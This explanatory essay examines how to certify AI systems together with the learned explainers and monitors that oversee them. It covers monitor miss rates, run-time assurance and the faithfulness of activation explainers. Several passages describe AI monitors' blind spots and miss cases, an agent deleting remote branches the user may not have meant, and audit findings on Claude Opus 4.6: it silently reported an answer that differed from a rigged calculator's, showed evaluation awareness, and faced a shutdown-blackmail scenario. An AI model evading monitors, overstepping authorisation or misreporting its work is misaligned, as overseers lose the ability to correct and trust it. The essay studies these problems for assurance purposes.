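# Certifying an AI system together with the machine-learned tools that explain or monitor it

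## What is certified when one learned model oversees another

To certify a product, an independent body examines evidence about a particular version and states in writing that this version meets a set of requirements for a particular use. Regulators and buyers have long relied on such statements for lifts, pacemakers and aircraft parts. Certification is newer for AI systems, and more complicated because much of the evidence about an AI system, and much of the protection against its errors, now comes from other AI models. For example, one model describes what is happening inside the system, and another reads what the system is about to do and can block it. An assessor certifying the system must decide whether to certify each model by itself or the whole arrangement as one thing.

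### Certificates, tests, audits and safety cases

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, supplies the usual vocabulary. It defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. Certification is one form of this, in which a third party, independent of the supplier and with no user's interest in the product, states that the product conforms. A supplier's own statement of conformity is called a "declaration". Most published figures on the tools that oversee AI systems come from the companies that built those tools, so they could support a declaration but do not amount to certification.

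Certifiers draw on both testing and auditing. A tester determines one or more characteristics of a product by a set procedure, such as how often a classifier errs on a fixed collection of cases, and may do nothing further. An auditor gathers information and judges how far the product, or the process behind it, meets requirements set beforehand.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues add that the argument must explain how the evidence supports the claim. They also want a separate "confidence argument" for why anyone should find the safety argument good enough. Suppose a supplier argues that its X-ray model relies on lung tissue and not on stray marks, and offers coloured maps of the model's attention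 as evidence. The safety argument uses the maps to support a claim about the model. The confidence argument has to establish that such maps show what the model relied on, which is a claim about the mapping tool.

Certifiers already face this situation. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme they developed with the certification company CertX. One of its objectives requires applicants to identify and document the methods that meet the system's explainability needs. The team identified 95 technical methods for assessing explainability, robustness and other properties of AI models. It also observed that the developers of the available toolboxes had worked largely apart from regulators and certifiers, so it is "not entirely clear" whether the tools are suitable for assessing compliance.

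### Explainers and monitors

The *primary system* is the AI system whose behaviour is to be certified. The tools used with it are explainers and monitors. An *explainer* gives an account of why the primary system produced an output, or of what that system represents internally. A *monitor* checks the primary system's inputs, internals, reasoning or outputs and flags or blocks suspected failures.

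In medical imaging, the typical explainer is a heat map. *PulmoX-Net* pairs a model that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories with Grad-CAM, a calculation that traces the model's answer back to the image regions that contributed most to it. The heat map is laid over the X-ray, with red marking the regions of greatest influence. A doctor has some reason to take the diagnosis seriously if the red covers a shadow in the lung, and reason to doubt it if the red covers a mark at the edge of the film. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps, all from correctly classified images, and noted that 9% visibly highlighted irrelevant artifacts.

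A language model's activations are the long lists of numbers it computes between taking in a text and producing the next word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced an explainer that turns these numbers into prose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes two extra copies of the model under study. It trains one copy to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the original, the better the description scores. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers report that this clue led them to malformed training examples, in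 which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

Monitors are more varied. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) survey those for the camera software of cars, drones and robots in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. In one of their examples, a dog crosses the road in front of a model that labels every pixel of a street scene from a fixed list of categories that doesn't include dogs. The model can't label the dog correctly but still gives it some label, perhaps with high confidence. A detector of unfamiliar images compares camera images with the training data and flags unfamiliar ones so that the vehicle can react. But Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar images are harmless and that models also make mistakes on familiar ones.

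Chatbot developers use safety classifiers to score each answer for forbidden content, such as instructions for making a weapon, before it reaches the user. If the score exceeds a threshold, the user gets a refusal instead.

The actions of an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and operating software, are more dangerous than its words. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's programming agent. Before a potentially harmful command runs, the monitor, which is another language model, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether the user authorised the step. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, although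 the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. The monitor is meant to stop such commands.

This last kind of monitor has spread quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes language-model review of an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both as common. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four successive automated layers for monitoring the company's internal traffic: *probes* (small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

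### Misses, false alarms and faithfulness

Anthropic tested its agent monitor on 52 dangerous actions that the agent had really attempted in employees' sessions, and on 10,000 commands and other tool calls from employees' everyday work. Turned from percentages into approximate counts, the results look like this:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 43 | 9 | 52 |
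| Everyday actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of failures that a monitor does not flag, here 9 of 52, or 17%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable cases that it flags, here 40 of 10,000, or 0.4%. *Coverage* is the probability that the monitor catches and averts a failure of the primary system, given that one occurs. A block stops the command before it runs, so coverage on these cases is 43 of 52, or 83%, provided the agent does not cause the same harm another way. A monitor that only sends alerts may have a low miss rate but poor coverage, because an alert helps only if somebody acts on it in time.

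Developers can trade misses against false alarms. Anthropic's monitor first runs a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking, then runs a slower check on whatever the filter blocked. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to about 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same setting.

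The 17% is an uncertain estimate. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also entered the collection because an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so failures that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each during ordinary work. The testers refused 143 of the commands, and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). That is strong evidence for relying on the monitor over tired humans. But the experimenters planted the commands, so the 89% doesn't measure how many of the agent's own failures the monitor would catch.

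This kind of count does not suit explainers, which should be judged on *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the behaviour. Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to check an explanation against. The clinicians in *PulmoX-Net* rated the heat maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility, but a map can look medically sensible and still misstate how the model reached its answer.

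Prose explanations can also contain *confabulations*, specific statements that sound informative but are false or unsupported. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation might name a king who appears nowhere in the text. A reader can check the text for the king, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training process rewards only successful reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

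### How a learned tool differs from a fixed rule

Safety engineers used monitors long before machine learning, and deliberately kept them simple. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile robot that must not collide with a human. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. An engineer can read the whole rule, check it against the physics, and predict what it will do for any pair of distances.

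No one can write down such a rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, or for deciding whether a vague sentence authorised a deletion. Developers instead train a model on examples or give a general language model written instructions. Either way, the tool has no complete specification. An assessor judges it by its results on the cases someone thought to test. Its confidence scores are a poor guide to how it will perform on other cases, because neural networks can be wrong with high confidence.

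A learned tool may also have a good deal in common with the system it oversees. A camera model and its detector may take in the same fogged image. Two models may share training data or a base model, the general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular jobs. Anthropic's explainer starts as copies of the model it explains. In the version tested on the 52 actions, Anthropic's agent monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same family of models as the agent. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), the main oversight of agents inside AI companies now comes from monitors that developers often build from their own internal models.

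For explainers, sharing a model with the system they explain can be an advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained to explain its own computations generally did better than a different model trained for the same job, even when the different model was much more capable. For monitors, sharing a model looks more like a risk, because the system and the monitor may have a *shared blind spot*, meaning a kind of case where both fail for the same reason. Anthropic guards against one cause of this by withholding the agent's messages from the monitor, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a bad command.

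In most of the remaining misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had apparently interpreted the request the same way. Their common training may have caused this, or two unrelated models might have misread the same loose phrase, but in either case neither the agent nor the monitor catches the error.

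### One unit or several

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the object of an assessment may be a product, a process, a system, data and much else, "or any combination thereof", so an AI system and the tools that oversee it can be assessed separately or together. The *unit of assessment* is the set of components, each in a stated version, to which a certificate's claims apply. In *separate assessment*, the assessor tests and certifies the primary system and each overseeing tool on its own. In *composite assessment*, they form one unit, though the assessor may reuse evidence about the parts.

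The intuition behind separate assessment is that the tool is an instrument, like a thermometer, which its maker can calibrate without knowing whose temperature it will measure. One monitor may serve dozens of primary systems, and assessing every pairing would multiply the work. Separate results also make it easier to tell which part is at fault, and they keep a good monitor from hiding a bad primary system. A combined score applies only to particular versions of the monitor and primary system, and developers often replace both.

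The opposing intuition is that a monitor's miss rate is only defined for a given set of failures, which the primary system produces. One version of Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of the agent's real overreaching but 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data. If an agent goes wrong once in 100 tasks, a buyer relying on the second figure would expect the monitor to miss about 6 failures over 10,000 tasks. If the first figure applied, it would miss 17. A new version of the agent that fails in new ways can change the miss rate again, even if the monitor stays the same. Explainers depend on the primary system even more directly, because an explanation can only be faithful to a particular model.

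Much of the disagreement thus turns on an empirical matter: how well a result obtained on one system's failures predicts the result on another's.

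## Deciding which learned tools belong in the unit of assessment

How well a tool's results carry over from one system to another matters only if somebody relies on it. An assessor therefore starts by listing every learned tool the supplier has used on or alongside the primary system. For each one, the assessor asks how much of the safety claim would still stand if the tool were wrong. The answer depends more on the tool's role than on its type. The same heat map might help an engineer find a bad batch of X-rays, support a statement in the safety case, or guide a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. Some tools, mostly monitors, act without waiting for a person.

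### Four roles

A *development aid* helps engineers find and fix faults before release. When Anthropic's prose explainer led researchers to malformed training examples, anyone could confirm the fault by reading the examples. A wrong explanation would have wasted some of the researchers' time but would not have affected the safety claim, which rests on tests of the finished system. Such a tool can stay outside the unit of assessment. The exception is a tool that can introduce a fault without anyone noticing, such as a model that labels training data. Safety standards handle this risk through the qualification of development tools.

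A tool becomes a *source of evidence* when the supplier cites its output in the safety case. If an explainer used this way is wrong, the system's behavior doesn't change, but the certificate may no longer be justified. An explainer must be much more reliable for this role than for debugging. An engineer looking for faults benefits from an explainer that is right some of the time, because the engineer can check each suspected fault by other means. But a certifier who wants to conclude that the model does not rely on stray marks has to trust the explainer when it finds nothing wrong.

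Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts in certification and explainable AI ("XAI") from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The interviewees largely expected explainers to be "at most a helpful asset" in certification. The main reason was that certification relies on comprehensive and correct information about a product, and explainers' output is not reliably either. Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, and some give different results when repeated. Two interviewees added that certifiers now check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but have no process for checking whether it is correct. A manufacturer that uses an explainer can submit false evidence without knowing it.

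Some of the experts disagreed, especially those who had used explainers successfully. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explainers find defects, so explainers should be used alongside testing and formal verification. The two positions can be reconciled, because finding a defect is much easier than showing that there are none. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks and spoke in early 2024, so their views are weak evidence about newer explainers. The reason the other experts gave still applies to any explainer whose correctness nobody has established.

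An explainer used as evidence needs testing together with the model it explains, even if the supplier never ships the explainer. A laboratory can verify once that software performs the Grad-CAM calculation correctly and reuse that result, but it has to test separately for each model whether the resulting maps are faithful.

A third role is *information for a human operator*. The safety claim is typically that a person will notice and correct the system's errors. This requires the tool to show something relevant, and the operator to understand it, believe it and have time to act. Fresz and colleagues heard of projects that failed because the intended users could not understand the explanations or because experts had no time to look at them. Interviewees also objected that a user who distrusts one black box now has to trust two. If the safety claim depends on the operator's corrections, the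 assessor needs trials in which real operators use the system and the tool together.

A supplier who calls the display a convenience and claims no safety benefit from it can justify skipping such trials only if the display does no harm. A heat map centred on a plausible patch of lung could lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis they would otherwise have questioned. The assessor should at least check that operators do no worse with the tool than without it.

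An *automatic guard* blocks or replaces the primary system's output at run time. If it misses a failure, there may be no other safeguard to prevent the harm. Guards therefore provide the strongest reason for composite assessment, although the best arguments for separate assessment also concern them.

### The case for assessing a tool on its own

Assessing monitors and products separately can greatly reduce the number of assessments, since five monitors and 40 products make 200 possible pairs but only 45 components. It also gives the monitor's supplier a clear responsibility, because the supplier can commit to a miss rate at a stated threshold and a buyer can hold it to that. Some tests also require data or skills that few buyers have.

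An image classifier that OpenAI (2026) published with its own model card illustrates these points. A model card describes a model's training, intended uses, test results and limitations. The classifier estimates whether a previously uncatalogued image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A company that wants to screen images in its own product can hardly test such a classifier itself, because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of such material, and could train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Other organisations can build the classifier into their own products. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes one such integration, into a free tool for reviewing and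 reporting flagged content.

Separate assessment also makes it easier to find evaluators who are independent of the primary system's developer. Testing a combined system requires access that the developer controls. A laboratory testing a published classifier needs only the classifier and a set of cases, and it can run competing products on the same cases.

The card also reports that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The signal therefore missed images tagged as showing Black children two and a half to four times as often as images of the other groups. An integrator who tested only the combined product, on a small mixed sample, could easily overlook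 this difference. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other suppliers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products do better. They also argue that published results help integrators choose thresholds and decide when to bring in human reviewers.

But an integrator can't simply copy the card's results into its own safety case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives results from early partners. At one, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, while at another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different outcomes, so they can't be compared directly. Even the same measure would vary between services, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the material is. If *p* is the share of images that are abusive, *d* the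 share of those that the classifier detects and *f* its false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of abusive images and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. On a service where one image in 1,000 is abusive, about 47% of its flags are correct. If only one image in 100,000 is abusive, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, and human reviewers may start dismissing them without looking closely. The detection results may carry over to a new service, but the integrator has to measure the reviewers' workload and response on its own service. According to ROOST, access to the classifier already requires an organisation to have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC.

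The role matters here too. Rodriguez and colleagues list several uses for such classifiers, including prioritizing reported cases and filtering uploads. A miss may only delay a case if investigators will eventually get to everything in the queue, but a miss in an upload filter lets the image through.

Component evidence is harder to reuse when the integrator configures the tool. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers two downloadable classifiers that judge content against a written policy supplied by the integrator. OpenAI's internal test used a strict rule that counted a case as correct only if the classifier matched the reference labels for every included policy. The larger classifier got 46.3% of cases right, and the smaller one 43.6%. A buyer who writes a new policy has in effect created a new classifier, and needs new test results for it.

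### When a monitor can carry the safety argument alone

In some designs, an assessor can certify the guard without knowing anything about how the primary system fails. One example is *Simplex*, a classic version of *run-time assurance*, in which a trusted component watches an untrusted one and takes over when necessary. Phan, Grosu and colleagues describe its three parts in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, proposes each action. A simple baseline controller can keep the system safe but may do little else. A decision module, the monitor, chooses between the two controllers. Engineers verify the baseline controller and decision module in advance and treat the advanced controller as a black box.

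In one of their examples, the system is a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover stops from speed *v* in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, where *a* is its maximum deceleration. Braking prevents a collision from any state in which this distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. Those states form the *recoverable region*. Before each action, the decision module checks whether the action would take the rover out of the region within one time step. If so, the baseline controller takes over.

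Suppose the rover is moving at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and is 12 metres from a wall. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it is inside the region. The network proposes accelerating at 5 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The rover would then need 11.03 metres to stop but have only 10.98 metres left, so the decision module rejects the action and brakes. If the network had proposed a constant speed, the rover would have needed 10 metres to stop and had 11 left, so the module would have allowed the action.

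The safety argument is short:

1. The rover starts inside the recoverable region.
2. The decision module rejects every action that would take the rover out of the region.
3. When it rejects an action, the baseline controller brakes, which also keeps the rover inside.
4. No state inside the region is a collision, so the rover never collides.

The argument requires no assumptions about the network. Phan and colleagues retrain the network during operation, while the baseline controller is in charge, without weakening the guarantee. An assessor can therefore certify the decision module, the baseline controller and the rover's brakes, and leave the network out of the safety claim. This is the strongest technical case for separate assessment. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI that manages communications networks.

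The second step fails when the monitor is learned. Nobody can prove that a trained classifier will reject every dangerous action, so the supplier can only estimate how many it misses. A verified decision module blocks every dangerous action, however often the network proposes one. But if a classifier misses 5% of dangerous actions, the number of accidents depends on how often the network proposes them and, because miss rates vary with the kind of failure, on which kinds of failure produce them. The assessor therefore can no longer leave the primary system out of the safety argument.

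A monitor can also apply a verified rule to bad information. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers know the full state of the system, and they acknowledge that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. If the distance to the nearest obstacle comes from a camera model that fails to detect a pedestrian, even a correct braking formula will give the wrong answer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, separate systems with highly assured guards from those without them on roughly these grounds. A guard that keeps a vehicle inside a fixed boundary needs only reliable position data, whereas a guard for a self-driving car has to detect other road users.

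In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept that some guards will have to use AI because perception is so difficult without it. They want AI-based checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Both properties are comparisons with the monitored system, so an assessor can't establish either by examining the checker alone.

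Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, suggest two questions for deciding whether a simple guard is possible. Can engineers identify a safe and useful region of operation and describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the learned component? Can a monitor detect departures from that region, and can a recovery function act on them? The rover easily meets these conditions. A chatbot probably does not, because nobody has a precise description of all harmless answers. A programming agent falls somewhere between. A fixed permission can block every deletion on a remote server, and an assessor can verify it separately. Blocking only the deletions that the user did not authorise requires judgement about language, so a learned monitor is needed again.

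### What engineers say about relying on the monitor

Some engineers dislike relying on the monitor alone for safety, even when it is not machine-learned. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people, two of them academic researchers, for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023). The five participating companies worked in areas such as vehicles, telecommunications and industrial cameras. Interviewees said that existing safety standards suit learned models poorly, so companies often ensure safety through monitors that do not use machine learning. A developer of perception systems complained that this had moved safety from the model to the monitor, and said, "It should be the combination of the two that makes up safety."

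A test engineer for automated driving told Heyn and colleagues that cars have little computing power to spare for monitoring. The engineer had also seen the share of true detections fall when the model's output had to pass a second check. The researchers recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which might allow a lighter and less restrictive monitor. The safety argument then depends on both, so the unit of assessment has to include both.

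Suppliers can make composite assessment difficult. Four interviewees said they had no access to the inner states of the models they worked with. The test engineer explained that this was not his team's choice: "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". Without that access, the integrator struggles to work out how the model might fail and what the monitor should look for. The supplier could show the internals to an assessor in confidence, without giving them to the customer. With ten interviewees, the study can't establish how common the problem is.

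### Choosing the unit

The table below turns these considerations into a starting point. If a tool has several roles, the assessor should meet the requirements of each.

| How the safety claim uses the tool | Form of assessment | Main thing to test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use it to find faults, which they confirm by other means | Separate, or none for the tool | The finished primary system |
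| The safety case cites its output as evidence | Composite with reuse of component evidence | Faithfulness to this version of the model |
| Operators see it, but the claim does not count on their corrections | Separate | Whether operators do worse with the tool than without it |
| The claim counts on operators using it to correct errors | Composite | Operators, system and tool in realistic trials |
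| It blocks failures by a verified rule, using reliable measurements | Separate | The rule, the measurements and the fallback |
| It blocks failures by learned judgement and serves many products | Composite with reuse of component evidence | Misses and false alarms in this product |
| It blocks failures by learned judgement and was built for this product | Composite | The system and monitor together |

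## Testing an explainer before its output counts as evidence

A supplier who cites an explainer in a safety case has to show that the explainer's output is faithful to the model under assessment. How the model actually reaches its outputs is unknown, so researchers test explainers indirectly. They change the model, the input or the explanation and check whether everything else changes as it should. Many widely used explainers do badly on these tests.

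### Explainers that score the input

One long-established kind of explainer scores each part of the input. Saliency maps, such as Grad-CAM heat maps of chest X-rays, score the regions of an image. LIME and SHAP repeatedly vary or leave out parts of the input and use the model's outputs to estimate how much each part contributed.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful saliency map should change too. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers became random, and they looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. Grad-CAM, another method, passed the test, but passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and such a map can still be misleading.

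Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods for scoring features on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. Of the 25 data scientists the team interviewed, 21 had often run into such disagreements, and practitioners tended to settle them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Unless an assessor chooses the method in advance, a supplier can try several and submit the explanation that makes its system look best.

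Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's answer and a baseline answer, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sum of the scores for each. SHAP has both properties. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a small change in a feature would change the model's answer. For sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks, the worst case satisfies

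share of real effects detected + share of non-effects correctly dismissed ≤ 1.

A coin toss also gets a total of 1. The theorem doesn't show that SHAP is this bad on a typical model, but a supplier can't assume SHAP does better without testing it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model with changed inputs.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of query for language models in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing a function that returns a random whole number. The function had two inputs, named "max" and "min". With these set to 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which is good evidence that the names caused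 it. A complete investigation costs about $1–2. When such an experiment is possible, an assessor has little reason to rely on an explainer's scores instead.

### Turning activations into words and back

Some questions, such as whether a model suspected it was taking a test, are harder to settle by editing a prompt. For these, developers increasingly use explainers that describe a model's activations in prose. One is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which led researchers to the malformed Russian training examples. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* describes an activation in words, and the *reconstructor* rebuilds the activation from that description.

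Researchers record the activation at one word and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages. The reconstructor, which is cut off at the same layer, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

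The usual measure of the match is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.6–0.8 for their explainers.

Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which guesses from a text what a model reading it might be "thinking about". During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the style of these summaries. The summaries and the penalty make the explanations read like sensible English. The reconstruction score alone would not ensure this, because it would be just as high for gibberish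 that the reconstructor could decode.

### Why a close match does not prove an explanation true

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction does not show that an explanation is true, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be false about what that activation does.

Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained one explainer for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way. For a second, they replaced the initial summaries with false statements Claude wrote about each text. The second explainer ended with a reconstruction score of 0.68, against 0.70 for the first, although another Claude model judged 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even for the normal explainer, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to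 7.6% during the main training.

One likely reason is that even a small amount of true information has a large effect. Claude was instructed to make every statement false, but it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a side experiment, Zhang and Turner trained an explainer on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, and it still scored 0.67.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in an explanation by changing one at a time to a false alternative, such as a different name or date, and running the reconstructor again. If the score barely changes, the reconstruction does not depend on that claim. On a publicly released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B, explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims mattered to the reconstruction (1.6–4.2%, depending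 on the threshold).

Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, a related test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test were equally insensitive, the corrected figure would still be under 10%. Rewording the explanations lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but hiding their content words reduced it to 0.04. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on the general subject. Simple probes also recovered few specific facts from the activations, which suggests that the verbalizer often added details that the activations did not contain.

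A false explanation can also score high because the verbalizer and reconstructor learn together and can develop a code in which a false word reliably stands for something else. Dingeto trained small models on made-up stories whose facts were known exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" damaged the reconstruction, while changing the true name "Mia" hardly affected it.

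Such codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of cases in which reconstruction depended on the coded words fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence. Large explainers may not have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their Claude explanations, shuffled the points and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. This makes codes that depend on exact wording unlikely, although a false word used consistently could survive translation.

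### How often the explanations are false

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four explainers that Anthropic had released for open models. A judging model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave three different wrong names.

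The same explanations still contained useful information. A judge who saw only the explanation and ten possible continuations of the text chose the right one 97–99% of the time. An assessor who tested only this kind of usefulness would rate the explainer very highly and miss the false names.

Lek and colleagues check claims against the source text, so a correct statement about what the model was planning to write next could count as unsupported. Their figures are therefore best read as rates of unsupported detail about the text. No one has a comparable figure for claims about the model's reasoning, and there is no obvious reason to expect those claims to be more accurate.

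Anthropic's larger explainer seems better. Zhang and Turner cite its results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% about named things and 24% about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues retrained explainers for three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The difference may come from the models or from how each team judged claims. Neither result supports using a rising reconstruction score as evidence that an explainer's claims are accurate.

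A related kind of explainer, the *activation oracle*, answers questions about an activation, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. This is convenient for an assessor with a specific question, but the oracle can use the question itself to make up an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' test scores by up to 10%. When asked about a response about electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name.

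Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list vague answers as another fault, because a sufficiently general answer can't be wrong. They also warn that an oracle may infer the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, which anyone with the transcript could do. Oracles also don't indicate how sure they are. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on models with a secret word trained into them. If the auditor can list the possible answers beforehand, the best method is to have the oracle score each one.

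### Prose explanations in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used its explainer in the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. In one test, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that answer. The researchers then confirmed this account with a different technique, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer.

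Some of the explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the misreported answer and not in the words before it. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. That interpretation is reasonable, but it shows how much an audit's conclusion can depend on human judgement about the explainer's output.

A more consequential use was detecting *evaluation awareness*, the model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every safety evaluation and still be dangerous in use. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined without mentioning a test, but an explanation of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

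Anthropic's researchers took explanations at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing evaluation awareness if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, they found awareness in 16% of responses to a test of destructive coding and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. The figure for a sample of ordinary conversations was below 1%.

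To check the measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared test transcripts with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and adjusted the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested. Measured awareness moved in the expected direction each time, though some differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld object that all three results would look the same if the explainer were detecting artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark, even if the model had no belief about being tested. On the blackmail test, the measure also found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because it sampled only 50 points in a very long response.

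The results support comparative claims, for example that the model treats one set of prompts as more test-like than another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as absolute. A safety case could cite the comparison as a reason to make a test more realistic, but not a low percentage as proof that the model had mistaken the test for real use.

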